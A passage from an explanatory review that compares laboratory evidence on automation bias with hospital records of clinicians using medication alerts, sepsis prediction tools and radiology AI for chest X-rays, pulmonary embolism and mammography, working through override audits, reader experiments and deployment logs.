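- Level 3 covers less serious interactions. A notice appears but does not interrupt.

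The practices' override figures concern level 2. The reason goes into the log, but it records only what the prescriber intends to do.

Other rules use test results. The same practices' software estimated a patient's kidney function from age, weight and a blood test. It changed the default dose and could suggest a substitute drug if the estimate was below a set threshold. Some hospitals use only passive alerts, lines of text beside the order that nobody has to answer.

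### What students did when the alerts were wrong

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients using a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine that was unsafe for them, usually seriously so. In three cases, the software correctly flagged that medicine. In another three, it failed to flag it but flagged a safe one. The remaining three cases had no alerts. The system also included a drug reference with the right answer, and the researchers had told the students to believe it over an alert.

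| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Working alone, the students caught about 51% of the harmful medicines. When the software failed to flag the harmful medicines, they caught 22%. Correct alerts prevented about five in six of the misses students made when working alone.

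A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), examined how students used the drug reference. In cases where they opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 18% when alerts were correct and 27% when alerts were wrong. Students who skipped the relevant page made more errors, but 46% of those who opened the page that contradicted a false alert still obeyed the alert. The analysis also cites an earlier finding that students who missed harmful medicines were under less mental load than those who caught them, which counts against the idea that they were overwhelmed.

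Several features of the experiment encouraged students to obey the alerts. Each student saw about six alerts, half of which were right, and the researchers described the alerts as highly accurate. They also told students to deal with any error by leaving the medicine out, which had no consequences because the patients were fictional. A doctor who cancels a real patient's painkiller still has to treat the pain.

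### What the logs and audits found

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For kidney alerts alone, they judged 27% to 87.5% appropriate.

This spread partly reflects how researchers chose the cases, which varied across four audits. Two audits come from the same Harvard-affiliated practices in the same three years, and one of these, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, covers kidney alerts. The third comes from Riyadh, and the fourth, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, comes from a Seoul emergency department.

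| Alerts | Overridden | Judged appropriate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, drug interactions (24,849) | 60% | 68.2% of 496 overrides | Eight from each of the 62 heaviest overriders |
| Harvard, kidney (4,120) | 78.2% | 29.4% of 289 overrides | Two-thirds from the 25 heaviest overriders |
| Riyadh, all medication alerts (4,446,730) | 95.2% | 79.5% of 307 overrides | Similar numbers from most alert types, common or rare |
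| Seoul, 20 often-overridden drug alerts | 92.9% of those audited | 92.4% of 382 responses | 200 logged as overridden, 182 logged as not |

The Riyadh sample overrepresents rare alerts. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up about 80% of all alerts, and when clinicians overrode them, reviewers judged the decision appropriate 86.5% of the time. Weighting each type of alert by how often it occurred raises the overall share of appropriate overrides to about 87%.

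Logs can also understate overriding. An earlier study at the Seoul hospital used only logs and found that doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts. Reviewers in the newer study read patients' charts and found that many doctors had dropped an order when the alert appeared, then entered it again within 48 hours. The reviewers counted these cases as overrides. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the newer one chose alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its alert database in between.

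The reasons prescribers log for overrides are even less reliable. At the Harvard practices, reviewers looked at 121 acceptable overrides in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, and found the monitoring in only 43. Across all reasons, 214 of the 496 audited overrides were acceptable and followed by the promised or expected action. In Riyadh, doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the reasons they typed themselves were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

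In the Harvard interaction audit, reviewers treated certain dangerous drug combinations as inappropriate whatever reason the prescriber gave. Some of those prescribers may have known something that justified the risk, so the audit partly measures whether prescribers followed a rule.

### Is overriding a mistake or a sensible filter?

Clinicians should be dismissing good alerts along with bad ones if alert fatigue explains the override rates, but mostly bad ones if they are filtering sensibly.

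The Seoul audit allows a test because reviewers judged both the alerts and the responses. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96%) but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), so they could tell the two apart only to some extent. They wrongly followed eight irrelevant alerts, and the reviewers could not judge six other responses.

A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have responded appropriately in 354 of 382 cases (92.7%), slightly more often than the real doctors did (92.4%). The overall score therefore doesn't show whether doctors considered the alerts carefully or dismissed them by reflex. The case for reading alerts depends on whether heeding the 13 useful warnings did more good than following the false ones did harm. These counts are small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant and less well about which responses were appropriate.

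The eight wrongly followed alerts are about 2% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 64% in the students' experiment. In Riyadh's much larger record, doctors accepted only 4.8% of all alerts. If about 87% of their overrides were appropriate, they wrongly accepted at most 6% of the alerts they should have overridden.

It is less clear that fatigue causes the overrides. In the kidney study, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those with fewer overrode 70%. Fatigue would produce that gap, but overriding alerts may also increase how many a prescriber sees. A prescriber who overrides an alert may see it again at every renewal, while one who changes the drug won't, and most of the audited overrides were renewals.

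The number of alerts does not explain the pattern either. Riyadh's software produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders. For instance, a doctor who needed 9 milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths and could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. Doctors overrode 93.6% of these inpatient alerts, but they also overrode 97.8% of outpatient alerts, which numbered only 38 per 100 orders. The Harvard prescribers averaged about 115 medication alerts each over three years, less than one a week, although some received far more.

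Most overrides in these records look sensible, but those of kidney alerts are an exception. If the audited overrides are typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 55% of all kidney alerts, compared with 19% of interaction alerts. The heaviest overriders don't explain this, since reviewers approved similar shares of kidney overrides from them (28.4%) and from other prescribers (31.6%). Such underreliance can hurt patients. In all five studies that examined harm in Poly and colleagues' review, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects.

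### Sepsis alerts that learn from patient records

Machine-learning alerts use patterns in past patients' records instead of fixed rules, which could make them more accurate. One such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins, detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment helps. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. With similar, older alert criteria, the share is below 20%.

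Clinicians responded to the alerts at a very high rate and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. In a medication log, the other 62% might look like a high override rate, but a nurse or doctor who considers a sepsis alert, examines the patient and rules sepsis out has used the aid properly. The clinicians who confirmed sepsis had seen the alert, however, and if some of them deferred to it, the 38% figure makes the system look more accurate than it is.

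The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that in a study of more than 590,000 encounters, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when they did not. But the clinicians decided which alerts to answer quickly. They may have been slower when the ward was crowded or the patient's symptoms were confusing, either of which could itself raise the risk of death.

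Better evidence on outcomes is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies had measured real-world outcomes. One was a Thai trial that randomly assigned groups of patients to the alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% without it. Those figures cover only patients who had sepsis, whereas commission errors would appear among patients the alert flagged wrongly, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. A broader meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), combined 18 studies and associated sepsis alerts with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%).

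The widely used Epic Sepsis Model has done much worse. The 2025 intensive care review reports that it flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for infection in the blood. A warning that comes after the doctor has ordered the test adds little. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which may have been reasonable.

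So machine learning alone does not make clinicians pay attention. The 2026 article suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data and in what they predict. Accuracy probably matters at least as much as clinicians' involvement in the design, and clinicians seem to judge each aid on its record. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston called medication alerts helpful. Another said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

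### Alerts that stopped and nobody reported it

Override logs record only how doctors respond to alerts. In Seoul, 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts, so about nine in ten orders drew none. If doctors assumed that an order without an alert was safe, the log would not record that assumption. A high override rate therefore does not rule out omission errors.

The software behind the Harvard override logs also supplied reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and some of them failed. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, describe one that suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still got reminders, while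 patients who started later never did. The number of reminders fell so gradually that the fault went unnoticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the reminder and it did not appear.

The team then plotted how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not worked for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so the rule could never apply. Wright and colleagues estimate from the alert's usual rate that about 177,000 reminders failed to appear. The number of children affected is much smaller, since the reminder could appear each time someone opened a child's chart.

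By contrast, users quickly reported faults that produced too many alerts. When a software upgrade caused a flood of reminders, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram, many users complained at once. Another fault, which recommended drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were already taking them, lasted 19 days. Clinicians who override most alerts evidently still notice when there are too many.

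The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 24 said that users' reports had helped to find one. Only nine had found one through ongoing testing. A hospital that relies on complaints will tend to find unnecessary alerts but miss alerts that fail to appear. The respondents were not a representative sample, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns of malfunction across organisations and record systems.

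These cases come close to a natural experiment that would test for omission errors, but Wright and colleagues counted the missing reminders and not the missing tests. Massachusetts requires lead screening, so paediatricians may have ordered the tests anyway. The lack of reports also does not prove that nobody noticed, since the researchers found that users often knew about malfunctions that the software's developers did not know about.

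The hospital's records could answer part of the question. Reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working during the 850 days, so researchers could check whether lead tests fell among two-year-olds alone. If testing fell only to the level of clinics that had never had the reminder, doctors had lost a useful prompt. A fall below that level would be overreliance, meaning that doctors had stopped checking for themselves because they expected the software to do it.

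### How the seven laboratory effects fare

| Laboratory effect | In hospital records | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People yield to wrong advice | Far weaker | Doctors followed about 2% of irrelevant alerts in Seoul, against 64% of false alerts among students |
| People miss what a silent aid misses | Plausible but unproven | Two reminders failed for years, but nobody counted the missed tests |
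| Expertise reduces the bias | Untested | Audits grade overrides and seldom examine accepted alerts |
| People drop an aid after seeing it err | Untested | The studies do not trace a doctor's responses before and after a particular mistake |
| People ignore an aid that gives many false alarms | Supported, though the cause is unclear | Seoul doctors overrode 15 of 28 relevant alerts |
| Heavier load raises reliance | Untested | The logs do not record workload |
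| People give good advice too little weight | Supported | Reviewers rejected 71% of audited kidney overrides |

Clinical practice differs most sharply from the laboratory in how often people follow wrong advice, but that rate can be misleading. Although the doctors in Seoul seldom followed an irrelevant alert, they received so many that they made this mistake eight times, compared with 15 times when they wrongly dismissed a warning.

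In the Harvard interaction audit, reviewers approved 58% of the overrides by staff physicians and 79% of those by other prescribers, although that gap may be due to chance. When an override was acceptable, staff physicians then took the intended action 47% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Experience did not keep staff physicians from neglecting good warnings. Finding out whether it helped them resist bad ones would require an audit of the alerts they accepted.

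Even the laboratory evidence on workload is mixed. Neither interruptions nor longer cases changed how often Lyell's students followed wrong alerts or missed errors that the software had not flagged. But the longer cases also did not clearly raise the error rate when students had no alerts, so they may not have been hard enough to have an effect. A hospital could run a stronger test by matching the time of each alert to the number of patients the doctor was treating, then auditing accepted and overridden alerts from quiet and busy hours.

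## Do radiologists treat a deployed AI as they do in reading experiments?

In both experiments and hospitals, radiologists look at an image and decide whether it shows disease. But in a reader study, where clinicians interpret a selected set of past images, their answers don't affect patients. The contrast in prescribing was clear, with students following false alerts and doctors dismissing most alerts. Radiology is harder to sum up because its experiments had conflicting results. In one, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, while in another, the least experienced readers believed the AI's mistakes.

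### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford University's health system. Most worked for companies that supply remote readers to US hospitals. The researchers varied, for each radiologist, whether an X-ray came with an AI's predictions and whether it came with the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each condition. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

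The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the prediction fell in the middle of the range. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did make radiologists more accurate.

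Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing gain to two errors in how radiologists combine evidence. Their model works with odds. Evidence multiplies the odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence turns up in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In logarithms, the model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

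Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. They call this "automation neglect", and define automation bias as the reverse, giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own. Radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

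Suppose one patient in ten has the condition, so the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, which is about 3.9 times the starting odds. The AI also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow, so its prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 30%. If she treats the prediction as a second clue, she multiplies her odds by 3.9 again and arrives at 62%. Underweighting the prediction makes the error smaller. With a weight of 0.26, the multiplier is about 1.4 and she arrives at 38%.

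That small shift can change the patient's care. Judging by their decisions, participants typically considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability of the condition passes one in three. The radiologist therefore goes from leaving the patient alone to recommending follow-up, although the AI has given her no new information.

Underweighting the AI leads to larger errors when it has information the radiologist lacks. If her estimate is 30% and the AI's is 1%, based on details she overlooked, the right combined estimate is about 4%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI, she gets down only to 19%.

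So a radiologist can rely too little on an AI in general and still make some mistakes by following it. In 22.5% of the readings, someone who ignored the overlap would revise their assessment in the opposite direction from someone who allowed for it, and in those readings the AI made radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They did not register the updating model in advance, so it deserves more caution than the finding that accuracy failed to improve, which doesn't depend on the model.

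### False flags and inexperienced readers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that in half of them the product had mistakenly marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. They also showed the radiologists five examples of the AI being correct beforehand, to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks first.

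The table covers the spots the software wrongly marked. The three readers in each group made a total of 30 ratings in each condition.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | With AI | Follow-up MRI recommended without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

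The residents' shift is large, and it resembles the result of the mammography experiment in which experience reduced the bias. But their readiness to believe the software also helped them find real aneurysms. They found all of them with the software, compared with 69% without it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66% with the software, though that drop could be due to chance.

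Each group had only three people, so one more neuroradiologist who was easily swayed by the software's marks would have undermined the result in the bottom row. Also, some follow-up recommendations may not reflect what readers believed, since two said that fear of legal trouble would make them follow up a flag they doubted.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Agarwal and colleagues measured the average weight that working radiologists gave to all of an AI's predictions, right and wrong, while Kim and colleagues measured how a wrong mark affects a reader. The participants differed too. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 of the radiologists from the X-ray experiment. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained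 from the AI. However, the median participant had six years of experience, so the study mostly compared qualified radiologists with more senior ones. Inaccurate predictions made readers perform worse.

Yu and colleagues also found that weaker readers did not reliably gain more from the AI. Weaker readers seemed to gain a lot when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but a radiologist who happens to read a set of cases badly without the AI will probably do better on them next time, with or without help. When the researchers used separate cases, the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant.

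### Five years of lung scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolisms, blood clots that block arteries in the lungs, at eight sites of a large academic health system. The software analyses each scan as it arrives. If it detects an embolism, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

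The sites switched on the software at different dates between August 2019 and July 2022. The records cover 117,063 scans, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024, but only 53,880 scans have an AI result to compare with the radiologist's. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Those averages weight every radiologist equally. Weighting every scan equally gives 98.2% and 83.7%.

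Overall agreement in the deployed system was 96.7%, which is about how often two competent readers would agree without consulting each other. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, ran an embolism detector over the past scans of 3,316 patients and compared the results with the radiologists' existing reports. The software missed 23 embolisms and raised two false alarms, while the reports missed 60 and contained nine false alarms. With 94 errors in total, the software and the reports disagreed on at most 94 scans, so they agreed on at least 97%.

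The change in how often radiologists rejected the AI's positive flags is more informative than the rate itself. They rejected about 30% in the first year and 12% in the second (around 13% in the body of the paper), and the rate then roughly levelled off. They contradicted negative results in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, and at least a quarter of radiologists rejected no flags at all in any given year. Among those who rejected flags most often (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from around 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then recovered their independence. Part of the spread must be noise. The 44 radiologists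 with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which implies about 32 flags, so one rejection could give somebody a rate of 100%. Women accepted 88% of flags and men 82%. Taken alone, this gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is one of many comparisons in the paper.

The software also logged how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered a flag. The quarter of radiologists who did this least hovered over 8% of flags on average and agreed with 81% of all flags. The next two quarters hovered over 18% and 26% of flags and agreed with 88% and 91%. The quarter who hovered most, over 45% of flags, agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think some radiologists disagree because they pass over the alerts and trust their own reading, while others inspect the AI's evidence closely and find reasons to reject it.

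If automation bias were the main influence, the radiologists who checked least should have agreed with the AI most, but they didn't. Hovering the cursor over an alert is a poor measure of checking, though, because radiologists can study the scan without touching the alert, and they may hover because they doubt the flag. In nearly all cases the alert arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so many radiologists may have begun to form a view before they saw it. Kim and colleagues' readers had to see the AI's output before they could begin to form a view.

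Time of day is a weak test of whether heavier workload raises reliance. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. Laboratory findings would predict this order if night staff have heavier workloads, but the differences are within the range of chance and are not direct evidence about workload.

Follow-up scans provide limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, both found no embolism on 54% of the repeat scans, and the same disagreement recurred on 31%. Where the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both found no embolism on 65% of the repeat scans, and both found one on 31%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 and 26 patients.

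A repeat scan is also an unreliable check on the first one, because treatment may have cleared a clot by then or a new one may have formed. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found an embolism on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans.

### Learning or automation bias?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in rejected flags. Radiologists may have seen what happened to flagged patients and learned that the software was usually right. They may have become less careful and started deferring to it. Or the hospitals' incentives may have pushed them to go along with flags regardless of their own judgment.

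All three predict fewer rejections. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to know which flags were false, but they had only the radiologists' reports, which the AI may have influenced. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a year, ten of them false. In her first year, a radiologist rejects the ten false flags and 20 real ones. In her second year, the log shows 12 rejections. These could be the ten false flags and two real ones if she has learned, or two false flags and ten real ones if she has become deferential.

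Individual radiologists may not have changed their behaviour. Radiologists in the AI period were active for an average of about 20 months in total, so many of the people reading scans in later years were probably not there at the start. The vendor also improved how the alerts fitted into the reading software, which could have made real clots easier to see.

Specialists could narrow the question by reviewing the flags rejected each year. If the software and the mix of patients stayed about the same, so did the number of false flags per 100. A radiologist who is learning should keep rejecting about ten false flags per 100 while she stops rejecting real ones. If the number she correctly rejects drops from ten to two, she must have accepted the other eight false flags.

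The study's outcome data can't settle the question. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. One-year mortality was 11.7% before the software and 11.8% after, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which is more than chance would explain. But the later patients differed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%, and the period included the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers plan to use the staggered rollout and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill and patients' health.

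### When specialists settle the disagreements

Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health did have specialists check who was right when radiologists and the AI disagreed. Northwell has 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres in New York, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the team collected 32,501 lung scans over 18 months, all analysed by Aidoc's software. Radiologists agreed with the software on 97.8% of scans. Chest radiologists reviewed all the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

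The counts below are approximate, worked out from the published percentages.

| Software | Radiologist | Scans | Specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | Embolism | 2,600 | Not reviewed |
| Embolism | No embolism | 170 | Radiologist right in 85.6% |
| No embolism | Embolism | 540 | Radiologist right in 89.8% |
| No embolism | No embolism | 29,200 | Not reviewed |

The radiologists found roughly 490 embolisms that the software had missed, about 15% of all confirmed cases, so they did not always take the absence of a flag to mean there was no embolism. They also wrongly rejected about 25 correct flags in 18 months, a small amount of underreliance.

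This comparison favors the radiologists. They knew the AI's result, so they presumably disagreed with it only when they felt sure, and people tend to be right more often when they are sure. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues compared the software with existing reports and found it more accurate than the radiologists.

The two rows that nobody reviewed leave a larger gap. They include any clot that both the radiologist and the software missed, and any case in which she deferred to the software when it was wrong.

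Goldberg-Stein put the sensitivity of the AI-informed radiologists, meaning the share of embolisms they found, at 99.2%. The counts in the table reproduce that figure only if the radiologists and the software were right whenever they agreed, so it is an upper limit. The radiologists found about 3,100 embolisms, and the only ones they are known to have missed are the 25 or so that the software flagged. If one in every 200 of the scans that both called clear contained a clot, the radiologists would have missed about 146 more embolisms, and their sensitivity would be about 95%.

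A hospital could estimate how often clots are missed when the radiologist and the AI agree by having specialists re-read a random sample of those scans without seeing either opinion. If the specialists found no missed clots in 600 scans, the hospital could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 200.

### Which experiment the hospitals resemble

The hospital records look more like the X-ray experiment, in that radiologists kept their own opinions and some still rejected a large share of flags after years of use. But underweighting the AI was a mistake for most radiologists in the experiment, where the AI outperformed most of them. The Northwell radiologists were usually right to disagree with their software, which missed 15% of embolisms. Part of the resemblance also comes from measuring disagreements, which can reveal underreliance but not overreliance.

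The field data are almost no help in estimating the size of the effect, because neither deployment recorded the radiologists' opinions without the AI. The effect could even be as large as it was among Kim and colleagues' residents. The Northwell radiologists rejected about 150 false flags. If they had accepted four in every ten false flags, there would have been about 250 in all, and the 100 they accepted would make up only 4% of the 2,600 embolisms on which they and the AI agreed.

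An extra 100 embolism diagnoses in 32,501 scans would barely change the diagnosis rate either, raising it by about 0.3 percentage points. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospitals, the share of scans with a diagnosed embolism went from 10.11% before the software to 10.25% after, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.5. So a bias of that size could go unnoticed in both health systems, and the affected patients would receive blood-thinning drugs they did not need.

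Experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists in the hospitals accepted the AI's flags. Those within five years of medical school accepted 83%, those six to ten years out 87%, and those more than 20 years out 81%. Chance could easily produce these differences. The result matches what Yu and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence against the aneurysm experiment, because novices might accept more false flags and fewer real ones and still have the same agreement rate as everyone else.

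The hospital figures also leave out most of the people whom the aneurysm experiment found to be vulnerable. They attribute each scan to the radiologist who signed the final report, normally a fully qualified one, and doctors within five years of medical school signed only about 4% of the scans. The qualified radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment showed no significant change either, so the experiment and the hospital figures are compatible for qualified staff.

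Residents and fellows often write the preliminary reading, and the health system's records identify them. Researchers could compare those drafts with the signed reports on flagged scans. If residents accept false flags at work as they did in the experiment, senior radiologists should be deleting embolism diagnoses from drafts on flagged scans more often than from drafts on unflagged ones, and more often than they did before the software arrived.

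## Do the harms seen in mammography experiments appear in screening programmes?

Breast screening allows a better test of the laboratory findings than lung scans do. In experiments, radiologists have made far more mistakes on mammograms when the advice they were given was wrong. Researchers have also compared screening with and without AI among hundreds of thousands of women, and one study assigned women to the two groups at random.

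A screening programme invites women without symptoms to have regular mammograms. In Germany and Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's images, and the programme recalls her for more tests if they find something suspicious. Besides sensitivity, screening studies report specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly clear.

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

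In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from nothing abnormal to very probable cancer.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
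|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. So experience helped, but these radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

As in Gaube and colleagues' study, nobody read the images without advice, so the gap between the two columns includes both the harm of wrong suggestions and the help of right ones. The gap still gives a rough ceiling for f, the chance that someone who would have been right follows wrong advice. If right suggestions did not make anyone worse, the radiologists would have graded at most about 80% of the images correctly without help. Wrong suggestions then misled the inexperienced radiologists on at most 75% of the images they would otherwise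 have graded correctly, and the very experienced ones on at most 45%. This assumes that the 12 images with wrong suggestions were about as hard as the others.

The scoring also counts mistakes that would make no difference to a woman's care, such as confusing grades 1 and 2, which programmes both treat as normal. Some of the bias was also towards caution. When the suggested grade was too high, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. In a clinic, that bias would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women, which is a smaller harm than a missed cancer.

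In a later experiment on missed cancers, *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial product that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers picked the cases so that the product was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked at least one region on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

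On the 14 cancers that the product had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. A typical reader thus found about ten of the 14 alone and five or six with the software, missing about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found (f = 0.45). This matches the ceiling for the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, but the match is partly luck, because one figure is based on grades and the other on cancers.

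False marks had the opposite effect to what automation bias predicts. On the 14 healthy women whom the product had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out something on this mammogram without the AI, but two did so with it. Low scores may have reassured the readers.

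The order of the readings may instead explain these results. Everyone read without the AI first and with it second, so the AI's effect cannot be separated from the effect of a second reading. If the readers had become less ready to recall women in the second round, they would have cleared more healthy women and missed more cancers, which is the pattern in both results. In that case they should also have missed more of the 26 correctly marked cancers. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have avoided the problem.

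The eye-tracking data offer some support for automation bias, but the changes were small. On the cancers that the product missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer every half-minute. Pesapane concludes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the readers' visual search contracted, but so small a contraction seems unlikely to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

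Less searching is not always bad. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, while spending more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This habit saves effort when the AI's marks are right, but it would lead a reader to miss a cancer the AI had not marked.

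Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists limitations that Taib's team acknowledged, including that the study used only one vendor's product and that its readers had little experience with AI. Readers who used AI daily might have learned where it fails, or might have come to trust it more.

### Does reading a test set resemble reading in the clinic?

Both experiments were reader studies. Researchers have checked whether such reading resembles clinical work by giving radiologists their own old cases.

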